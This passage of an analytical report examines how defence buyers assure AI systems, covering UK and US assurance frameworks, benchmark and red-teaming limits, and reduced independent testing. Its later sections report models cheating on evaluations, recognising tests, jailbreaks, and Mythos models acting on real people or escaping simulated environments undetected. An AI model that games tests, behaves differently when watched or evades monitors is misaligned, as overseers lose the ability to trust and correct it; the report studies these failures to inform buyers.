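The directive also calls for resilience (the ability to recover from failure) and maintainability (how easily engineers can correct and update the software). For the drone, a buyer could measure resilience as the seconds the detector takes to resume after losing its video feed, and maintainability as the days the supplier takes to correct a fault and repeat the tests. One measure could not replace the other in the safety argument, and a table of hits and misses would include neither.

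### What suppliers owe, and what happens after delivery

The Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in AI from suppliers as in AI it develops itself. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, repeated this in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). Buyers must have suppliers show that they are competent to deliver a product that is reliable for its intended use. For a safety-related model, suppliers need suitable people, processes and experience, and evidence to support the safety argument. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented.

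Most developers build on open-source or commercial components, which the ministry acknowledges are hard to check as thoroughly as custom-built software. A supplier must give compelling arguments that using these components has not undermined confidence in the result. If the evidence falls short, the ministry's own team may have to produce what is missing.

Once the system is in service, the organisation must monitor both its environment and its performance. The environment is often easier to monitor. The drone can log its height and the angle of the sun automatically, but a person has to review recordings to find vehicles that the detector missed. The brigade needs both kinds of monitoring because new camouflage could halve the detection rate even if every flight stayed within the approved conditions. After retraining, testers must check old behaviour as well as new, since learning a new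 skill can make a model lose an existing one.

The directive requires monitoring at an "appropriate" rate, which the team decides. Writing the duty into a contract is a separate problem.

### The Defence AI Centre's framework and model card

The Defence AI Centre's AI Assurance Framework supports these duties with a model card template, a risk assessment that uses the five ratings, and guidance on the questions assessors should ask. Teams across UK defence now use the model card, according to Cooke's procurement brief for CSIS.

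The Centre published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026. The lawyer Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that teams using the handbook keep each model card up to date so that others can audit or reuse the model. The handbook also calls for data cards and for a system card, which records the risks of the whole system and the environment in which people use it.

In the brigade's case, the model card should include the 86% hit rate and the weakness in low sun, and the system card should include the four-hour shifts and the lack of any link to weapons. An official with only the model card could assess part of the claim about reporting and almost none of the other three claims.

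The cards contain evidence but no explanation of why it is sufficient. In a policy brief, Powell and Oswald (2024) set out a model for UK national security agencies in which the assurance case is the central document and a system card supplies evidence for it. CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024) includes a template for the card. Suppliers and customers both contribute to the card, which suits the drone because the supplier knows how it trained the detector and the brigade knows how long its shifts are.

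### The first year

JSP 936 requires defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and to submit yearly statements of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) compiles the first statements. Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer, including the Royal Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had adapted the Centre's framework to their own work. A few were not yet using AI.

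The ministry calls its progress "formative". Every statement identified a shortage of qualified people, which the ministry describes as the most significant challenge. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms and were still working out how to apply broad policy to particular systems.

The ministry concludes from the organisations' own accounts that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. The report contains no figures on how many systems have a completed assurance case, how long a case takes to complete or how often reviewers reject one. It is therefore better evidence that the ministry has created the posts than that the safety arguments are sound.

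The report also refers readers to an introductory guide to assurance, one of the "Biscuit Books" from Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory. In its own account of assurance, the ministry warns that without it, defence may use a system while it is still unsafe, or wait too long and lose the benefit.

### A similar framework for US defence

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a version of this approach for the Pentagon. It is by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Every system has the same top-level claim, which is that within its defined scope and throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". This claim covers effectiveness as well as safety, so a detector that was harmless but useless would fail.

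The work has three phases. During preparation, the team writes the supporting claims and decides what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will accept or reject the case. Doing this before the main tests makes it harder to select favourable results later. In the second phase, the team tests the system, fixes the problems it finds and checks the fixes, and repeats this until reviewers accept the top-level claim. After fielding, the team monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unexpected risk appears.

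Kapusta and colleagues worry most about offices that test in isolation. Security testers may attack a robot's software without considering misleading images, while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both could then pass the robot even though a printed patch in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. A single safety argument covering both offices' work should expose this gap, provided that someone includes a claim about misleading images.

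Like JSP 936, the framework does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk. It also leaves each programme to choose its test methods and allocate roles.

### Whether the arguments are too slow

It takes time to collect the evidence, write the case and find a reviewer, and the team may have to repeat the work after every update. In 2025 the European Defence Agency, the EU body that supports military cooperation, noted that defence AI needs new model versions faster than a full qualification cycle allows. The agency called for new ways to formalise the trade-off between safety and operational speed, as Cooke reports for CSIS.

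Kapusta and colleagues reply that the present arrangements are slower. They argue that separate offices make developers repeat tests and write slightly different reports on the same system, while a single case can reuse existing safety and security documents. This is plausible, but they haven't measured the saving, and they concede that programmes need more detail to apply the framework.

Cooke proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same conditions. A new model design, a new operating environment or a changed risk would still require full requalification. An assurance case makes this easier because its structure shows which evidence an update affects. If the supplier retrains the detector and changes nothing else, the brigade must remeasure the hit rate and check that operators can handle any new kinds of failure. It can keep most of its evidence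 on preventing wrongful attacks.

### Comparing bids

Officials can't compare two safety arguments as easily as two scores. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions about certifying autonomous machines, notes that several guidelines exist for structuring an assurance case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but that requires objective acceptance criteria, which are hard to devise.

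The buyer can reduce the difficulty by writing the claims itself. If the brigade gives every bidder the same four claims, an official can compare the evidence for each in turn. The official could also measure every detector's hit rate with the same test, for instance in the AI Model Arena. One bidder might still have better evidence on reporting and another on preventing wrongful attacks, and the official would have to decide which mattered more. With a composite score, whoever chooses the weights makes that decision in advance.

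### Bias, secrecy and the shortage of reviewers

A developer that writes the safety case for its own system may try to show that the system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises this concern about the most advanced AI models, and lists confirmation bias, overconfidence and groupthink among the likely causes. The supplier of a vehicle detector has similar incentives. The paper proposes a dialectical method, in which one side defends the case and another searches for defeaters.

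This works only if the challengers are competent and willing to say no. Powell and Oswald quote a warning that assurance can easily become "a rubber-stamping exercise" if the buyer's scrutiny is weak. Reviewing a case for an AI safety function takes deep expertise in both safety assurance and data science, and the ministry has too few qualified people. Common scores require fewer experts, because a few can design one test for dozens of bidders, whereas each assurance case needs its own careful review. Cooke suggests that the ministry buy testing and validation from accredited firms independent of the supplier.

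Reviewers have a harder job when a supplier refuses to reveal its data or its model's design, which it could hide in a sealed section of the case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* describes the conflict between safety and intellectual property as fundamental. Under JSP 936, a team that has a good reason for lacking full visibility should find another way to understand the system well enough. For example, the brigade might let an independent assessor read the sealed section and report on it.

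### How much evidence is enough

JSP 936 specifies who must approve a system at each risk level, but not the minimum evidence the approver should accept. Cooke calls for published minimums to fill this gap. Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and listed the adequacy of evidence and argument among eight areas of difficulty. According to PulseAugur's summary of their work, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they consider the directive a sound foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

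The ministry would argue that how much evidence is adequate depends on the use. A sample of 200 vehicles might be enough for a traffic survey but far too small for a weapon. Technology also changes quickly, and suppliers might treat a published minimum as all they had to provide.

That is a good reason to avoid a universal hit rate, but the ministry could still set minimum requirements for the work done instead of the result. The US system safety standard already does this by requiring more analysis and testing for software that has more control over something dangerous. For a major risk, the ministry could require verification by a separate team, a trial with typical users, and a written answer to every defeater that an independent reviewer raises. The brigade would still choose its own thresholds. Without such a list, two risk owners could read the same case and reach opposite decisions,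 and a supplier would have to guess how much evidence to include in its price.

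## The argument that these measures do not fit general-purpose models

An assurance case starts from a stated use, but a general-purpose model does not come with one. Suppose a brigade buys a large language model to summarise patrol reports. Within a month, staff are also asking it to translate intercepted messages and suggest routes, although nobody has tested it for either job.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the AI industry's usual measures cannot support such purchases. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. They start from the traditional engineering approach to dangerous technology, in which a society decides how much risk it will tolerate and engineers then show that a particular system stays within that limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year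 per million people, about the risk that people already accept in daily life. Starr thought technical experts should estimate risks and leave democratic governments to decide which were acceptable.

Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies have set their own targets and tests instead. The main tests are benchmarks, which score a model on a standard set of tasks, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs.

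On one common scale of traditional safety targets, a safety function at the lowest level may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in the companies' safety frameworks. For example, the companies claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they do not define the term or give a probability.

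Khlaaf and West's evidence that the new tests have displaced the old ones is mixed. They cite Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. The task force assessed broad capabilities instead of following established defence practice, and it ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments with users. But the department's testing manual and guidebook already tie tests to a mission, as Khlaaf and West want. The manual omits generative AI, however, so the gap is wider for a language model than for a vehicle detector.

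Few people can compare what the tests covered with what soldiers do with the models, because companies keep much about their models private and armed forces classify how they use them. Some companies do publish a great deal. The system card for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models runs to more than 200 pages, according to a review titled *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. But outsiders cannot learn from any document about a model whether an army is using it to summarise patrols or to choose targets.

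### No fixed conditions of use

The brigade could list the conditions its vehicle detector was meant to work in, and testers could try the detector at and beyond each limit. Nobody can write an equivalent list for a model that accepts any text on any subject. Without an operational design domain, testers can't tell an edge case from ordinary use or say how much their tests cover.

Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. No standard test covers all vehicles, because a helicopter and a lorry face different hazards. They argue that a good score on puzzles is likewise no evidence of how a model will perform in command and control or in finding targets.

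One of their examples is translation. The models of the time were much less accurate in Arabic than in English, but Israeli forces used them to transcribe and translate intercepted messages in Gaza. Those translations could feed into other systems that recommended targets, so a translation error could lead to further errors. A model's average score across many languages would not have revealed its lower accuracy in Arabic.

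Khlaaf and West also say that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is too sweeping for current models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2026 that two models had completed one of its multi-step cyber-attack simulations. The rest of the argument holds, because a highly capable model can still have an unknown failure rate in a particular job.

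### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark may not measure the property in its name. Suppose a supplier reports that its model scored 85% on a "laws of war" benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions. A model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would get that score. In service, users don't give the model options to choose from. An officer may ask whether a building is a lawful target without mentioning that it contains a clinic, and a safe adviser would ask what is inside. A model that never asks could still score 85%, because the benchmark tests recall of the rules rather than the safety of the model's advice.

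A model can also reach the right answer in a way the testers did not intend. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated network. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, or probing the scoring software for the answer. If such an attempt succeeds and nobody notices, the benchmark records a hacking skill that the model may not have.

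AISI reads transcripts by hand to catch cheating by models, and believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published results. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. If a supplier reports only a final score, the buyer cannot check the transcripts for cheating.

Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes a model's measured capability. A score from a data centre may therefore overstate how well the model will perform on a small server in one of the brigade's vehicles.

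Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, calls this kind of measurement "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. That is a reason to doubt what a benchmark score means, but it doesn't make the score useless. Khlaaf and West argue from engineering principles and examples, and do not measure how well benchmarks predict results on military tasks. A buyer could check how well a benchmark predicts results on its own task by testing a few models on that task and seeing whether the benchmark ranks them in the same order.

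### Failures without a failure rate

Red-teaming finds faults that ordinary tests miss, but it does not show how often they will occur. Suppose a red team sends the patrol model 2,000 prompts and gets a dangerous answer to 40 of them. This 2% is not the brigade's failure rate, because the testers chose prompts they expected to cause trouble. They also dropped attacks that failed and tried variants of those that worked. More variants would have raised the figure without any change in the model.

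To estimate how often a model will fail in service, the buyer needs to know how often each kind of request will occur. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to 0.1% of ordinary reports and to 30% of reports that contain a false order disguised as a message from headquarters. If one report in 1,000 contains a false order, the overall failure rate is about 0.13%. If an enemy gets into the reporting system and plants false orders in one report in ten, the rate is about 3.1%, more than 20 times as high. The red team can estimate the 30% figure, but the share of reports that contain false orders depends on what the enemy does.

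Some red teams report their results as the time they needed to find a failure. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government news release from December 2025, reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models it needed several hours, about 40 times as long. AISI still found some weakness in every system it tested.

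This helps a buyer estimate how much effort an attack takes. But an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it or pass it on, so later attacks may take seconds. The number of hours also depends on the attacker's tools. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

Khlaaf and West add that the term "red-teaming" misleads buyers. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI red-teaming is closer to the stress tests that engineers run at the limits of a system's permitted conditions, but a general-purpose model has no such limits. They also think the safeguards that companies build from red-team findings are too brittle for safety-critical work.

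### Changes after the test

Companies use red-team findings to alter a model's safeguards, so the version the red team tested is often not the one on sale. The supplier can later change the model again, along with its filters and hidden instructions. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the brigade using it may not notice the change.

AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by mid-November Anthropic had released versions 5.1 and 5.2. One model can also become two products. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra software that screens for dangerous content. A test of Mythos is therefore weak evidence about how often Fable gives a harmful answer.

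The July test shows how much the configuration matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. But AISI tested the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. A buyer therefore can't take 21% as the rate for a generally released model, and this test provides no other figure for one.

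A supplier's risk rating can also change. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A buyer that had copied the earlier rating into its safety argument would have had to reopen that argument.

### Models that suspect a test

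All these measures assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

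Mythos 5.2 may suspect that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would in service, but the test can't show a buyer whether it does. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see misbehaviour in five, a rate of 0.5%. Suppose also that the model suspected a test in 960 of the trials, including all five in which it misbehaved. Only the other 40 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. A model that misbehaved 7% of the time would get through 40 trials without misbehaving about once in 18 attempts. If the brigade's everyday requests rarely arouse suspicion, the results are therefore compatible with a misbehaviour rate in service of 7%, 14 times the measured rate.

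More trials of the same kind would help only slowly, because 96 of every 100 would again arouse suspicion. The 40 trials may also be unusual in some other way, such as being easier.

Suspecting that a setting is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. A measured rate of misbehaviour could therefore overstate how often a model misbehaves when it believes the people are real. However, Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated.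 For a buyer, a bad result still counts heavily against a model, although good results are now weaker evidence than they used to be.

Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is due to better training or to awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause also matters because the effects of better training should carry over to the brigade's work, while good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test might not.

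To correct a measured rate, a buyer would need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives neither. Anthropic does report in the card that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts in one audit, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

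Switching to another supplier may not help. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within months. Disguising the test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent that worked out the institute's name from inside an isolated test environment, despite AISI's initial efforts to hide it.

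### What a buyer can do in reply

A buyer can answer three different parts of the sceptics' case by restricting the model to one bounded application, retesting it after every update, and keeping the test data private.

| Sceptics' objection | One bounded application | Retest on every update | Private test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed conditions of use | Answers it | No help | No help |
| Benchmark may not match its name | Mostly answers it | No help | Helps if models have memorised answers |
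| Red-teaming gives no failure rate | Answers it for ordinary use | No help | No help |
| Supplier can change the model | No help | Answers it if the buyer learns of every change | No help |
| Model may recognise the test | Helps where real past cases exist | No help | Helps a little |
| Secrecy hides the gap | No help | No help | Makes it worse for outsiders |

The brigade could limit the application by building an interface that accepts only patrol reports, returns a summary in a fixed form and gives the model no other tools. It could then take 500 past reports at random, ask officers to list the important facts in each, and count the summaries that omit any of them. If 15 do, the failure rate for patrol reports is 3%. This test measures performance on the job itself, so the brigade does not have to infer it from a benchmark score.

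Khlaaf and West could accept most of this, since they want assessments to address specific uses. General scores are weak evidence, but a buyer can measure a language model once the buyer has decided what job the model will do. The brigade then gives up some of the flexibility that made the model attractive, and it has to stop staff from using an unrestricted version for other tasks.

Past reports also contain few clues that they are part of a test, because they were once real work. But they don't cover dangers that have not yet happened. If no enemy has ever planted a false order in a report, testers have to invent one, and the model may detect that it is a test. The restrictions are better protection against such dangers than a measured rate. A model that can only return a summary cannot attack anyone's network, whether or not it detects a test, although an officer could still act on a false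 summary.

Retesting works only if the brigade knows when something has changed. The contract should require the supplier to announce every change, including those to filters and hidden instructions, and to keep the old version running until the new one passes. Testers can then give both versions the same 500 reports. The cost of retesting depends on how much people have to read. AISI warns that checking for cheating slows its work, and that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time to check properly. It has also released a tool that stops a test once the estimates are precise enough, which should save some computing.

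The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that tests before release are necessary but would rely less on them, favouring staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This would catch some later changes and some behaviour that a model shows only in use. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated test environment, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

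Keeping test data private stops suppliers from training a model on the answers. AISI has long withheld its detailed methods and results to prevent manipulation, according to the trade body techUK (2024). AISI pointed out in 2024 that state testers can also use national security information that a company would never see. But a secret set of multiple-choice questions on the laws of war would still test recall, and a model can detect that it is being tested without having seen the questions before. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier also receives the questions the first time they are used.

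Keeping the data private gives outsiders even less to check. A state tester with access to both the model and the classified use could partly make up for this. AISI is an obvious candidate, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

### The AI Security Institute's guidance

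The weaknesses that a buyer cannot fix are mostly in how companies develop and test their models. AISI addressed these in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), which sets out the practices and controls it considers most urgent. AISI says that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

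The guidance is mainly relevant to a buyer for the objections about changing models, test recognition and secrecy, where the evidence has to come from the developer. It concerns the development of models in general, so it cannot supply conditions of use for the patrol model. It also does not bind developers. AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements, but hopes that the practices will later inform formal standards. An international network of similar institutes, including those of the UK and the US, completed its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

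A buyer can still use a tender to give voluntary guidance some force. The brigade could ask each bidder which of AISI's practices it follows, what evidence it has, and how often its model misbehaves when there are signs that it is being tested and when there are none. A bidder that has never measured this difference would have to say so before the sale.

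## The argument for fielding sooner with less independent testing

When a tender requires more evidence, bids take longer to prepare and check, and the brigade has no detector while it waits. People who want to field AI sooner argue that buyers tend to ignore the harm that waiting can do.

The brigade's invented results illustrate how much harm a delay could do. Operators with the detector reported 77.5% of vehicles in time, short of the 80% threshold but well above the analysts' 60%. Suppose 20 vehicles approach the crossing each week, and the official holds the system back for six months to improve it and repeat the exercise. Of the 520 vehicles that approach during the delay, analysts would fail to report about 208 in time, compared with 117 for operators using the imperfect detector. An attack by one of the 91 additional vehicles missed could kill soldiers, and nobody would record the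 delay as a test failure.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

Supporters also point to the pace of change. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received its first aircraft in 2011, while the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a UK parliamentary committee that AI product timelines run to weeks or months. If a supplier releases a new model every six weeks, the results of a six-month test will apply to a version that is four releases old. Goussac and Boulanin add that Ukraine's experience shows that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures.

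The third argument is that soldiers produce better data than testers. Ten brigades with the same traffic would encounter 200 vehicles a week, more than the 120 in the exercise, and a real enemy would hide in ways the exercise crews had not thought of. Ukraine comes closest to this model. Its Brave1 programme, launched in April 2023, runs an online marketplace where military units can buy more than 1,000 products directly.

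Even in Ukraine, products that Brave1 funds or sells reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, although few details are public. Goussac and Boulanin caution that it is difficult to judge how much AI has affected recent wars because precise information is lacking. Some of the strongest advocates of speed, including Palantir and Anduril, would profit from faster sales.

The argument about lives also assumes that the new system is better than what it replaces. In low winter sun, the brigade's detector would make its operators worse off, and the brigade knows this only because testers looked for the weakness.

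### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026) made speed official policy on 9 January in its memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He said the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

Hegseth estimated neither risk and did not distinguish between uses. The rule is easier to defend for a model that drafts supply requests than for one that recommends targets.

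The memorandum's position on testing is less clear. Hegseth called for the department to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities including data sharing, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. This could mean removing whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees some testing rules themselves as obstacles.

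A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. It cannot waive the operational testing that the law requires, but it could presumably waive many of the rules on testing AI in DoD Manual 5000.101, which is department policy.

The memorandum also sets out what the department will measure.

| Quantity | How the department will use it |
|---|---|
| Deployment velocity and operational cycle time | Monthly reports on seven leading AI projects |
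| Speed and impact | Ranking a wider group of AI projects |
| System usage and mission impact | Main basis for deciding what to fund or drop |
| Days from a model's public release to its deployment | Limit of 30 days, as a primary criterion for buying models |
| Model objectivity | Benchmarks, also as a primary criterion for buying models |

None of these measures directly counts errors, accidents or harm. Mission impact comes closest, and could include harm if the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, chose to define it that way. Usage is a poor guide to quality because the brigade would record full usage even if its operators left the detector running and ignored the alarms.

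Other department rules still call for error measures, but Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. A programme manager choosing between a longer test and a better monthly speed figure now has a clear reason to choose the better speed figure.

### The UK's three-month route

The UK has also shortened its timetable. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence set a maximum of three years for digital programmes and said it would field basic versions quickly and then improve them. In April 2026 it opened the three-month route for software and AI that Cooke describes for CSIS.

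Comparing this with the earlier average of 6.5 years for contracts above £20 million probably exaggerates the gain for AI, because that average presumably includes ships and aircraft, which take longer to specify than software. Even so, a three-month purchase could deliver a language model before its supplier has released several successors.

A team using the fast route should still need a safety argument under JSP 936. Three months is enough to run competing models through an existing test such as the AI Model Arena, but too short to gather some other evidence. For example, if the brigade opened a competition in June and chose a detector in September, nobody could have flown it over snow at the crossing. The contract could allow for this by limiting use to the conditions already tested and making later payments depend on a winter trial.

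### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Before the memorandum, Hegseth had reduced the Pentagon's capacity for independent scrutiny. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed services' operational tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam.

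Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He said these functions hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems, and he expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported another possible motive, citing sources who said the decision was partly triggered by the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a missile defence programme.

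The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the cut | After the cut | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | not reported |

Of the original 126 posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gave a lower starting figure of 94 employees, so accounts of the size of the cut vary. Based on authorised posts, the office had about 2.1 programmes per civilian post before the cut and 3.8 in January 2026, even though its list of programmes was much shorter by then. Some programmes left the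 list for ordinary reasons such as completed testing, cancellation or a merger, and others left because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". In a June 2025 statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren predicted that it would lead to service members' deaths (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Former officials who spoke to Defense One were less alarmed. They thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cut mainly reduces outside scrutiny of those tests.

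GAO found that the office could no longer oversee programmes as broadly or as deeply. Staff said they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. Ending a support contract also cut off their access to test data for about two months. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, and staff feared the services might use that route to avoid testing requirements.

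These findings concern weapons in general, not AI in particular. But Military Times reports that one of the two directorates the office abolished had handled emerging technologies. AI programmes are also likely to use fast routes, where the office has the least oversight.

Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 defence act by requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In a letter released in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the department was not meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). As of May, the department had not justified the cut or sent Congress a required analysis of its effects. By the end of July, the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website (see also Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight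 concerns*).

GAO described a higher risk of undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. The lack of an identified case is only weak evidence that the cut was harmless, because such faults can take years to appear, and there are now fewer people looking for them and fewer public reports recording them.

### Who measures if the state does less

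When a government tests less, someone else has to measure safety and reliability. The main candidates differ in what they know and why they want a good result.

| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Full access to the model and its data | Loses the sale if the result is bad |
| A company the supplier hires | Outside expertise | Wants more work from the supplier |
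| A company the buyer hires | Works for the user | May lack access, and the buyer may want a pass |
| An accredited third party | Someone has checked its competence and impartiality | Few AI standards exist to accredit it against |
| An independent state office | Does not depend on the sale | Needs staff and a protected budget |

The conflict of interest is greatest when the supplier chooses and pays the tester. A tester who fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Even without falsifying results, the tester might favour the supplier by choosing easier footage or describing a serious weakness as a minor limitation.

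Even honest testers' reports can mislead a buyer if the supplier chooses which one to submit. Suppose a detector's true hit rate is 83% and the contract requires 85%. On a test with 200 vehicles, the detector has about a 26% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier hires five testers, each with different footage, and submits only the best report, the chance of a pass rises to about 78%.

The buyer can prevent this by choosing the tester, paying a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and requiring the supplier to disclose every test it has commissioned. Suppliers can still bear the cost if the buyer charges every bidder a fee.

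Paying the tester directly doesn't remove every conflict of interest. An official who has spent two years on a programme may also want it to pass, and a tester who wants to keep that official's business will know this. Congress had a similar worry about the armed services when it made the Pentagon's test office independent.

### The UK roadmap for third-party assurance

The British government hopes that private testers can supply much of the missing capacity. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers companies that check AI systems made or used by others. DSIT counted 524 companies in the wider UK assurance market, with about 12,500 employees, but these third-party companies make up a relatively small part of it.

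The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) could not tell how good AI assurance providers' services were. No existing certificate for AI assurance skills came from an organisation approved by UKAS, the national accreditation service. DSIT also cited a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of testing. Professional certification or registration would cover individual testers, process certification would cover a method such as a bias audit, and accreditation would cover the testing company. DSIT chose to start with individuals, by setting up a consortium to develop the profession and a skills framework. By June 2026 BCS, the professional body for IT, was leading this work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

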